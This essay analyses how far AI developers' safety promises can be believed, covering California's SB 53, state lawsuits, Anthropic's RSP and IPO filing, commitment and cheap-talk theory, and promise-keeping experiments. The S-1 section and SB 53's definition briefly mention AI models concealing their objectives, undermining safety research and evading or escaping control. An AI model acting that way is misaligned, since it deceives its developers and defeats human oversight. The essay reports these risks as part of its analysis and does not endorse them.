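States have their own versions of this law. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Altman personally. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. In the complaint, the office claims "personal knowledge" of the defendants' public statements, but makes its other allegations only "upon information and belief". Anyone can prove what a company said in public, but to prove that it was false, the state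 needs the company's internal documents or a witness who was there.

### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company.

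The legislature left the content of the framework to the developers. A company has to say how it sets thresholds, but it can set them high. Once it publishes the framework, it has a legal duty to comply with it. The attorney general doesn't need to argue that a framework implies compliance, as investors unsuccessfully did in *Hewlett-Packard*, because failing to comply is itself a violation.

A developer can still change its framework. It must review the text at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Pacific Bell had to give its managers reasonable notice before it ended their job-security policy, but SB 53 doesn't require advance notice. A developer could therefore weaken a threshold, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its reasons three weeks later. It can't lawfully keep a material change secret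 past the 30 days, or ignore a safeguard that is still in the published text.

The act also bans two kinds of false statement. Frontier developers of any size may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A speaker who sincerely believed a false claim but had no reasonable grounds for it would therefore not be exempt. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than Rule 10b-5, which requires at least recklessness.

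The statute covers a narrower subject, however. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would fall outside the statute, so a state would have to rely on consumer law, as Florida has.

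Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly analysis. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more than the fine, unless a court counted many violations. Oddly, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalties section mentions only large ones.

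### Is an employee's post the developer's statement?

SB 53 forbids a developer to make misleading statements but doesn't specify whose words count as the developer's. Courts would probably apply agency law to decide. A system card or a press officer's reply would clearly count. A chief executive who describes the company's safety tests in an interview is also very likely speaking for it, because that is part of the job.

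A researcher's unapproved post labeled "views my own" probably isn't the developer's statement. The researcher is also unlikely to face a penalty under the act, which provides penalties only for large developers. The case is harder when a company presents its head of safety as its public voice on the subject, and she posts test results on a personal account alongside posts about her private life. The Tesla case suggests that the company's use of the account matters. If the company regularly refers journalists to the account or reposts what she writes about testing, the attorney general has a decent argument that the company made or adopted her statement.

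An employee's post can be evidence against the developer even if it doesn't count as the developer's own statement. If a company says in its system card that it completed its tests before release, and the researcher who ran them posts that two were unfinished, the attorney general has a reason to demand the records.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. The group responded that if the rules were unclear,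 OpenAI should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026).

Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires only that a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself, so its complaint is only an allegation unless the attorney general takes it up.

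The outcome of a dispute like this depends heavily on who interprets the framework. Inside a company, its own officers decide what an ambiguous sentence means, but in a lawsuit under SB 53 a judge would decide, and OpenAI's reading would be one side's argument. OpenAI could also argue that it had described its compliance in good faith, but that defence would be limited because the act's good-faith exception covers false statements and not failures to comply.

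### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that developers would have to be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". It added that the law would formalise practices Anthropic already followed, such as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic then wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept the RSP voluntary, though a reader of the endorsement might have expected the RSP itself to become enforceable.

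Anthropic explained that the RSP reflects what it thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". The RSP and the compliance framework also use words differently. In the RSP, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and says that it does not adopt any statutory definition. A single document would have to use both meanings or shift the RSP's focus toward incidents that are terrible but much smaller. The compliance framework also has to serve other regulators.

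The separation has a legal benefit that Anthropic doesn't mention. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If that means only the document Anthropic chose as its framework, Anthropic can break a commitment that appears only in the RSP without breaching the duty to comply. An attorney general might reply that the statute defines a framework broadly, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and that the RSP also fits this definition. The reading that favours Anthropic seems more natural, because the act describes a framework written to cover the ten required subjects, but no obvious rule of interpretation settles the question.

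Anthropic may be free to depart from the RSP, but the law still prohibits it from falsely claiming to have followed the policy. If Anthropic announced that it had followed the RSP's procedure for assessing a dangerous model when it had not, that would be a misleading statement about its "management of catastrophic risk", whichever document contained the procedure. The law therefore gives outsiders more reason to trust an official report that Anthropic *has kept* a voluntary commitment than to trust the commitment itself.

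The argument for the arrangement is that a company can make more ambitious commitments in a document that carries no fines. If the attorney general could sue over every line of the RSP, Anthropic's lawyers would presumably remove the most demanding ones. The drawback is that outsiders have to check which document a commitment appears in. An employee who says "we're legally required to do that now" may be confusing the two documents.

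### New York, the European Union and federal law

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it into line with that law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

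The European Union has its AI Act and an accompanying voluntary code of practice. The act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply whether or not a company signs the code, but signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, and the European Commission listed both Anthropic and OpenAI among the first signatories. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework, follows it and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy, so the regulator may see more than the public does.

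The possible fines are also far larger than California's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. European officials have much more leverage than Californian ones when a developer doesn't follow its framework, at least for models offered in Europe.

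Federal law could displace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. The order can't override state laws by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Still, how far an outsider can rely on a developer's SB 53 framework depends partly on whether SB 53 survives.

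### Anthropic's share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which carries much heavier liability. A company must file this document with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public, and it includes the prospectus for investors. The SEC reviews such filings but doesn't vouch for their accuracy. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood when it takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, who must show that they investigated with reasonable care to avoid liability. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts, but it excluded initial public offerings.

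The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Facebook, now Meta (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model (one with aims its developers didn't intend) could undermine that work. It added that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

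The State of AI, a little-known site, argues that talk of existential risk had no downside for Anthropic, and even helped its brand, until the company had to repeat it in a prospectus. This is partly right, because Anthropic now faces liability if its account of the dangers is misleading. But investors sue over risks that a company hid or played down, and hardly ever over risks that it exaggerated, so lawyers advise companies to list everything. A warning that Anthropic's models *could* escape control is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks an escape is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, even complains that the filing downplays the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

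Anthropic's changes are more informative. Rijo reports that in an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic added that, based on internal estimates, it "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. When it is reached, Anthropic plans, among other things, to log and analyse all critical development work and to submit its risk reports to at least one disinterested outside expert. The added sentence is specific, relies on information that only Anthropic has, and appears in a document for which Anthropic is liable.

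A warning of this kind can also mislead if the event has already happened. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. In 2023, an appeals court let shareholders sue over that warning. If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold when it wrote "may imminently", it would have a similar problem.

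The filing also treats the company's outspokenness as a risk, warning that Anthropic's positions on AI safety may bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Nolan includes Amodei's personal reputation among the most striking risk factors. The filing is more cautious about commitments. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only together with the rest of the industry, a position to compare with Amodei's own essay on pacing.

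### What the stock market listing changed

The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). When the sale closed two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

These investors have little say in running the company. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote to enforce the RSP or to scrap it as too expensive. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that Anthropic warns investors that its directors and managers may be hard to replace.

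Anthropic's listing mostly gave investors the ability to sue. The company must now file regular reports, which its chief executive and finance chief must certify. If the company or a senior executive makes a false claim about safety and the share price falls when the truth comes out, thousands of people will have a measurable loss and a lawyer willing to take the case. Before the listing, only a relatively small group of private investors and employees could have been in that position.

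Listing also made it easier to sue over Anthropic's public purpose. Under Delaware law, stockholders normally need 2% of the shares to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against that purpose. At a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million was about 24,100 shares of Anthropic, which a foundation worried about AI safety could afford. Its lawsuit would probably still fail, because a court will accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

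None of this gives a right to people who own no shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. SB 53's transparency reports are a modest version of this, but they carry far less liability than a prospectus.

### Does liability teach companies to say less?

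Critics worry that these laws punish the companies that disclose the most, because a developer that publishes nothing about its monitoring can't misdescribe it. The case law supports this worry, since *Cigna* favors companies that make vague statements and JinkoSolar got into trouble for detailed ones. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, even when another rule required disclosure. A lawyer who reads these cases will tell a client to say no more than "we take safety seriously."

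Staff have even more reason to be careful. After the Tesla settlement, company lawyers had to approve some of Musk's posts in advance, and a listed AI developer may well want similar control over its researchers. Test results that might move the share price are now inside information, so Anthropic has a new reason to keep employees from discussing them. Securities law also restricts what a company may say publicly while it is registering shares. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft registration on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), so if its staff said little about the company's prospects between then and November, their silence is poor evidence of what they thought.

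The objection is weaker where the law requires a company to disclose information. Under SB 53, a large developer can't avoid liability by publishing no framework, and it has to report its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It isn't liable for an honest and reasonable mistake in describing them. The November amendment to the S-1 is an example of liability producing more information, since Anthropic disclosed an approaching safety threshold despite an obvious commercial reason to keep quiet about it.

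When a law enforces a company's promises, the company can nearly always choose to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI both put their minimum commitments in the compliance framework the law requires and keep more ambitious ones in a voluntary document. Legislators could prescribe the safeguards themselves, but they would have to know which ones work. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the developers. It also gives an employee who wants stricter rules a practical reason to argue for putting them in the compliance framework, where the attorney general can enforce them.

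## The theory of credible commitment and the value of testimony

Regulators can do little when a company breaks a promise in its voluntary safety framework. Whether the company keeps the promise depends mainly on what it wants when a model fails a safety test, and on what it would lose by going back on its word. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly for promises made by governments and business partners. Their work suggests that sincerity does less to ensure a promise is kept than one might expect.

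### Why a sincere promise may not last

The standard explanation comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which described what economists now call time inconsistency. This arises when the plan that looks best today stops being best after other people have acted on it.

In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it wants people to believe it will never pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, the government would rather build the dams than let the houses flood. People foresee this and build the houses, and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. A government wants inventors to expect a monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it.

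Their main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment equals its normal rate plus λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation), where λ is positive. A government can therefore reduce unemployment only by letting prices rise faster than people expected. If it has promised stable prices, it has a reason to break the promise as soon as people have acted on it. People anticipate this, so expected inflation rises too, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. At every step the government does what is best from that point on. Its mistake is to treat people's earlier decisions as fixed, although those decisions depended on what people expected it to do.

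Kydland and Prescott stressed that such policymakers need not be "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, so it does not require conflict between groups.

An AI developer that promises to pause if a test fails gets much of the benefit before any test fails. The promise helps the company hire researchers who worry about safety and gives legislators a reason to hold off on regulation. By the time a test fails, the company already has these benefits, and only the disadvantages of pausing remain. A chief executive who made the promise sincerely might then weigh everything honestly and decide to continue. An employee's assurance that the leadership is sincere may therefore be accurate but still a poor guide to what the company will do.

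The theory of credible commitment can sound too cynical. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) observed that most people do what they say most of the time, without working out whether it benefits them. But he thought cooperation comes under strain when something unusual happens and the stakes are high, and a failed safety test on a company's most valuable model is such an event. A developer's record of publishing its reports on time is weak evidence of how it would behave then.

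### When cheap talk is informative

Cheap talk is a statement that people can make or break without penalty, but it can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will report only roughly where the truth lies, and that reports can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

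Suppose a model's risk could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the company wants outsiders to believe that the risk is 10 points lower than it is. Outsiders can't trust an exact figure, because the company would understate it. They can trust a report with two grades, where "low" means below 70 and "high" means above 70. Those who hear "low" will guess 35, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" will guess 85. If the true risk is 70, the company wants them to believe 60, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no preference between the grades. Below 70 it prefers "low", and above 70 it prefers "high". If the company wanted to understate the risk by only 5 points, it could credibly use three grades. If it wanted to understate it by 25 or more, outsiders would learn nothing from its report.

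MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that talk can reveal everything when the two sides have the same interests and nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed. Outsiders should therefore ask what a speaker wants them to do. A safety researcher who wants the same thing as the public can tell outsiders a lot even if she risks nothing by speaking, though less if most of her savings are in the company's shares.

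### How to make a promise costly to break

Words alone do little, so a company that wants outsiders to believe its promise has to change its own incentives. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the general method as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so his claim that $16,000 is his limit is true.

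The trick fails if the seller can pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. So when an AI developer commits to a penalty, it matters who would collect it. A developer might promise to pay its main investor $500 million if it trains a model past a danger point, but the investor may well profit from the training and waive the money. A charity that would want the money is a better choice.

Schelling also explained why companies should value the "right" to be sued. Nobody would lend money to a company that no court could hold to its debts, so being open to lawsuits lets it make a believable promise. Reputation can also make a promise believable, but only if the public can see both the promise and whether the company kept it. Visible loopholes weaken a commitment. For example, in 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies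 and less to others. It hadn't fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone, and its commitment wasn't believable.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) calls the things that people put at risk in this way hostages, and links them to specialised investments that are hard to reverse. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009), an employer pays to train someone who might then leave for a better offer. If the employee buys a house near the job, leaving becomes more expensive. The purchase may also reveal that he doesn't expect other offers. An AI developer that uses safety promises to recruit staff has given a hostage of sorts, since some of them may quit if it breaks those promises.

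In his lecture, Williamson also warns about promises to interfere only in exceptional cases. A company that buys a smaller one may promise to leave it alone unless stepping in would clearly benefit both. But the buyer decides what counts as a benefit and keeps the accounts, so it has little reason to stick to the promise. A developer that promises to overrule its safety team only when necessary is in much the same position.

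Political scientists have applied these ideas to war. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands, for example with a public pledge that voters would punish it for abandoning, or it can sink costs by spending money upfront, for example on mobilising troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, despite a greater risk of war. He acknowledged that real crises don't always follow this logic. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, replied that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money and improves the chance of winning. He argued that leaders can then bluff.

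An AI developer can't recover money it has already spent on safety research, whether or not it later pauses development. The spending is evidence of the company's priorities, but it gives the company no new reason to keep a promise to pause, whereas a penalty for breaking the promise does.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's list. Instalment costs fall due later whatever happens. The running cost of OpenAI's new monitoring is roughly an instalment cost, though OpenAI could stop paying it. The sender can recover reducible costs by keeping its word, as when a developer gets a deposit back after it pauses. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made signals more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. A small deposit might therefore persuade people more than a small donation would, although the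 experiments dealt with international politics and measured only what people believed.

### A small model of a promise to pause

A simple inequality brings most of this together. A company keeps its promise to pause only if

**breach cost + harm it cares to avoid > cost of pausing**

The breach cost includes fines, lost customers and staff who leave. Harm here means only the harm the company itself cares about, which may be much less than the total harm.

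Suppose a company would lose 5 by pausing, gain 2 from the harm avoided, and lose 1 by breaking its promise to pause. Since 1 + 2 is less than 5, the company breaks its promise. If someone adds a penalty of 4 for breaking it, the sum rises to 7 and the company keeps it. Raub's hostage model gives the same result, since a promise holds in that model when the hostage is worth more than the gain from breaking the promise. Here the gain is 5 − 2 = 3, so a loss of 1 for breaking the promise is too small and a loss of 5 is enough.

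Any penalty above 2 would have worked. If each unit is $100 million, the penalty has to exceed $200 million, which is far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The margin can also disappear. If a rival launches a similar model and the cost of pausing rises to 8, the company will continue despite the penalty. The rival's launch may also reduce the harm that a pause would prevent, which makes pausing even less attractive.

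A free right to amend weakens the promise even more. The penalty of 4 applies only if the company breaks its rule, so the company can avoid it by rewriting the rule first. If rewriting causes embarrassment worth 0.5, the company compares 0.5 + 2 with 5, amends the rule and carries on. In effect, the penalty for a breach is never higher than the loss from amending.

Advance notice of amendments restores some of the commitment. If the promised pause would last a year and an amendment takes six months to come into force, the company has to stop for at least six months or pay the penalty. Kydland and Prescott suggested something similar for governments, where rule changes might take effect only after two years. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see a departure from them. SB 53 doesn't require a delay before amendments take effect.

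### What a statement is worth as evidence

Outsiders don't know the numbers in the inequality, but they can use Bayes' rule to treat staff statements as evidence about them. In the rule's odds form, the odds that a claim is true after hearing a statement equal the odds before hearing it, multiplied by how many times as likely the statement is if the claim is true as if it is false.

Imagine 400 AI companies, of which 100 would pause and 300 wouldn't, so the chance that a given company would pause is 25%. Staff say "we will pause" at 90 of the companies that would and at 180 of those that wouldn't, where many of the speakers are sincere but mistaken. Of the 270 companies where staff say this, 90 would pause, so the statement raises the chance to 33%. The statement is 1.5 times as common at companies that would pause (90% against 60%), so it multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 1:3 to 1.5:3.

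The table applies the method to other kinds of evidence, each on its own. All the percentages are invented.

| What outsiders observe | Companies that would pause | Companies that wouldn't | Chance of a pause, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff say "we will pause" | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Nobody on the staff says it | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| The company accepts a large penalty for not pausing | 50% | 10% | 62.5% |
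| An insider warns that the company won't pause | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Accepting the penalty is much better evidence than giving the reassurance. Half of the companies that would pause never accept a penalty, but companies that don't intend to pause rarely take the risk. Silence is also stronger evidence than the reassurance, because the reassurance is so easy to give that outsiders should wonder why nobody will give it. Silence means little, though, when there is an innocent reason for it, such as lawyers telling staff to keep quiet before a share sale.

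Suppose ten employees say "we will pause." If an outsider treats them as ten independent witnesses, she multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, a factor of about 58, and concludes there is a 95% chance of a pause. But if all ten are repeating what the chief executive told them at one briefing, the last nine would have said the same thing whatever the company was going to do, so their statements add no evidence and the probability is still 33%.

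Real cases usually fall in between. One of the ten might have written the shutdown procedure, another might have watched the company rehearse it, and a third might have heard the board discuss the cost. Suppose those three pieces of evidence are independent of each other and of the briefing, and each multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the other seven know only what they heard at the briefing, the outsider has four pieces of evidence, and the chance is about 63%. Similarly worded statements posted on the same day suggest a single source. An outsider learns more by asking each employee how they know than by counting them.

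The insider's warning in the last row of the table is a statement against interest, because the speaker may lose a job, friends or the value of their shares by making it. People seldom risk that much for something they don't believe. With these invented numbers, it would take six independent reassurances to outweigh one such warning. The example with the two grades of risk leads to a similar conclusion, because the unwelcome report was also the more precise one. "High" meant a risk between 70 and 100, while "low" meant anything from 0 to 70.

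The weight a statement deserves depends on the speaker's own interest. A former employee who is raising money for a rival may gain by criticising the company, and a company that lists every danger in its share prospectus is protecting itself from lawsuits. A warning that a model is dangerously capable can also work as an advertisement. A willingness to speak despite personal risk is evidence only that speakers believe what they say. An engineer who resigned over one bad test result may not know that her colleagues repeated the test and found a mistake.

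### The case for flexibility

The theory of commitment, taken alone, seems to favour the most rigid promise a company can make, but a rule written in ignorance can be worse than judgement. As Fischer recounts, economists thought discretion was the better choice until 1977, because anyone who is free to choose can adopt whatever policy a rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott showed that this freedom has a drawback, since other people anticipate how policymakers will use it, but they didn't show that every rule is better than judgement.

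Ignorance can also be a reason to have a rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes an older argument that policymakers with poor information should let the money supply grow at a constant rate, because their attempts to steer the economy could make things worse. But that argument holds only if the rule does little harm when it is wrong, and a rule like "pause whenever this test fails" may not meet that condition if the test is bad.

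To extend the pause model, suppose that pausing work on a truly dangerous model prevents harm to the world worth 20, of which the company counts only 2, and that pausing still costs 5. If only one failed test in five reveals a real danger, always pausing gains 4 on average and costs 5, so the rule does more harm than good. A well-informed judge who cared about everyone would pause only in the real cases, for an average net gain of 3. The company, left to its own judgement, would never pause, because 2 is less than 5.

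The result changes if the test is better and half of its failures reveal a real danger. The rule then gains 5 on average. The ideal judge still does better, with 7.5, and the company's judgement still gains nothing. People who argue for flexibility tend to imagine the ideal judge, while those who argue for rules tend to imagine the company, so they disagree partly about who would be using the discretion.

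Credible rules also tend to be crude. Schelling pointed out that a convincing threat must leave little room for judgement, so it has to depend on something visible and may need an arbitrary limit, such as penalising people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. AI developers face the same trade-off when they set thresholds for abilities that no model has yet shown. Anthropic has already had to reword one such threshold, and Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended revising the RSP more broadly.

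The strongest argument for an escape clause in a promise to pause is that, if another developer is about to release an equally dangerous model, pausing may prevent almost no harm and hurt the company more than ever. But a company can usually find a less careful rival. As with Pacific Bell's job-security policy, the clause's credibility depends largely on whether outsiders can check that its condition has been met.

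Kydland and Prescott would have allowed quick changes in emergencies. A safety framework could go further and let the company tighten a rule at once but make it wait several months before loosening one. The company could then correct a threshold it had set too high, but could not abandon one in the week it became inconvenient.

### Claims that outsiders can check

The theory of cheap talk assumes that outsiders can't check what they hear. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with theories of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it, and treats the two as ends of a range. When outsiders can check claims, companies find it hard to stay silent. The company with the best safety results publishes them. Outsiders then think less of the companies that haven't published, so the next best has a reason to publish too, and so on. This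 happens only if outsiders know that the companies have results.

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and several dozen co-authors applied this way of thinking to AI developers in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that ethical principles weren't enough and that developers should make claims that others could test. Their proposals included outside audits, rewards for people who find safety problems, shared reports of incidents, records of how developers build their systems, and more precise measurement of the computing power projects use.

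Several of these ideas have since become practice or law, at least in part. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release. SB 53's rules on outside testers and incident reports address two more of the proposals. Each measure makes some false statements riskier, though outsiders still depend on the companies for much of the evidence.

Penalties also depend on checking. In the pause model, the breach cost of 5 deters the company only if it expects someone to find out. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected breach cost falls to 2.5. Adding the harm of 2 gives 4.5, which is less than the cost of pausing, so the company breaks its promise. It keeps the promise only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 60%.

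In such cases, Schelling advised writing the agreement in terms of something both sides can observe, even if it isn't quite what they care about. For a pause, that might be the computing power a particular data centre uses. Brundage and his colleagues' proposal for measuring it would help, but when OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its largest planned run was on hold, outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's own statement.

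## Experiments on promises and studies of companies outside AI

In laboratory games, many people give up money to keep promises they could break without penalty, even though such promises are worth little according to the theory of commitment. People are less reliable when someone else made the promise or when a group has to keep it, and both situations are common inside a company.

### Promises between strangers

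Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, anonymously paired 460 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A first decided whether to trust player B. If A refused, both got $5. If A agreed, B could either take $14 and leave A nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, in which case A got $12 unless the die came up one. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a one.

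When nobody could send messages, 44% of Bs chose to roll, though a purely selfish B would always take the $14. The share rose to 67% when B could first write A a note. In a version where both players got $7 if A refused, notes from B raised the share from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B made no difference. Across the two versions with notes from B, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. Promises were almost three times as common among Bs who rolled as among Bs who didn't, so hearing one should nearly triple the odds that B will roll.

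Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing others. Rolling costs B $4, so if B feels 50 cents' worth of guilt for each dollar A earns below what A expected, he rolls only if he thinks A expects more than $8. A promise raises A's expectations, so B would feel guiltier about breaking it. In the experiment, Bs who thought that A expected more rolled more often. But perhaps people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects.

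Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these explanations by switching partners. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange short messages in pairs, and most promised their partner that they would roll. A random draw then gave one player in each pair a similar choice: keep €14, or take €10 and roll for the partner. Before choosing, half of these players got a new partner who had exchanged messages with someone else. They knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier messages, but the new partner didn't know about it. Many of the switched players therefore had a partner who was counting on a promise made by someone else.

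Players who had made a promise and kept the same partner rolled 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but were then switched to a partner who had received one from someone else rolled only 54% of the time, about as often as when the new partner had received no promise (52%). The switched players realised that partners who had received a promise expected more, but this made no clear difference to whether they rolled.

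Many safety promises at an AI developer would be inherited in this way. A researcher says that training will stop, but an executive makes the decision, or a head of safety makes a promise and leaves before a model fails the test. Vanberg's result suggests that the executive or the successor may act much as if nobody had promised anything. They might still pause, as more than half of his players were generous even when they had no promise of their own to keep. But an outsider would learn more from asking the successor what she thinks about pausing than from rereading her predecessor's promise.

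The comparison is loose because Vanberg's switched players did not work for the same organisation. A successor takes over an office and its reputation, and her board may have adopted the promise. A 2019 experiment with 226 students in Rome also produced a different result. It used the same switching method, but only the player who would later decide whether to roll could send a message. Players who had made a promise rolled 74% of the time for their original partner, 70% for a new partner who had received someone else's promise, and 59% for a new partner who had received none.

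One possible reason is that Vanberg's players wrote back and forth, so they may have felt they had a deal with one particular person. An employee's public post is more like the one-way promises in Rome. If the Rome result is the better guide, a successor is more likely to honour an inherited promise when she knows the public has heard and believes it.

### Which promises people keep

The finding that non-binding promises are associated with cooperation has held up. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the 2006 experiment under stricter anonymity to test whether players had kept their word only to impress an observer. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original. But the wording of a promise matters. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), when players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, they behaved much as they did without messages.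 A stock phrase about safety in a company's policy may be similarly weak evidence.

Students in these experiments played for about the price of a meal, so the results may not hold when more money is at stake. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied much larger sums on the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two finalists talked and then secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Of 574 finalists, 53% chose to split. The share was higher for small jackpots and levelled off at around 45% for medium and large ones. A promise to split still strongly predicted a contestant's choice.

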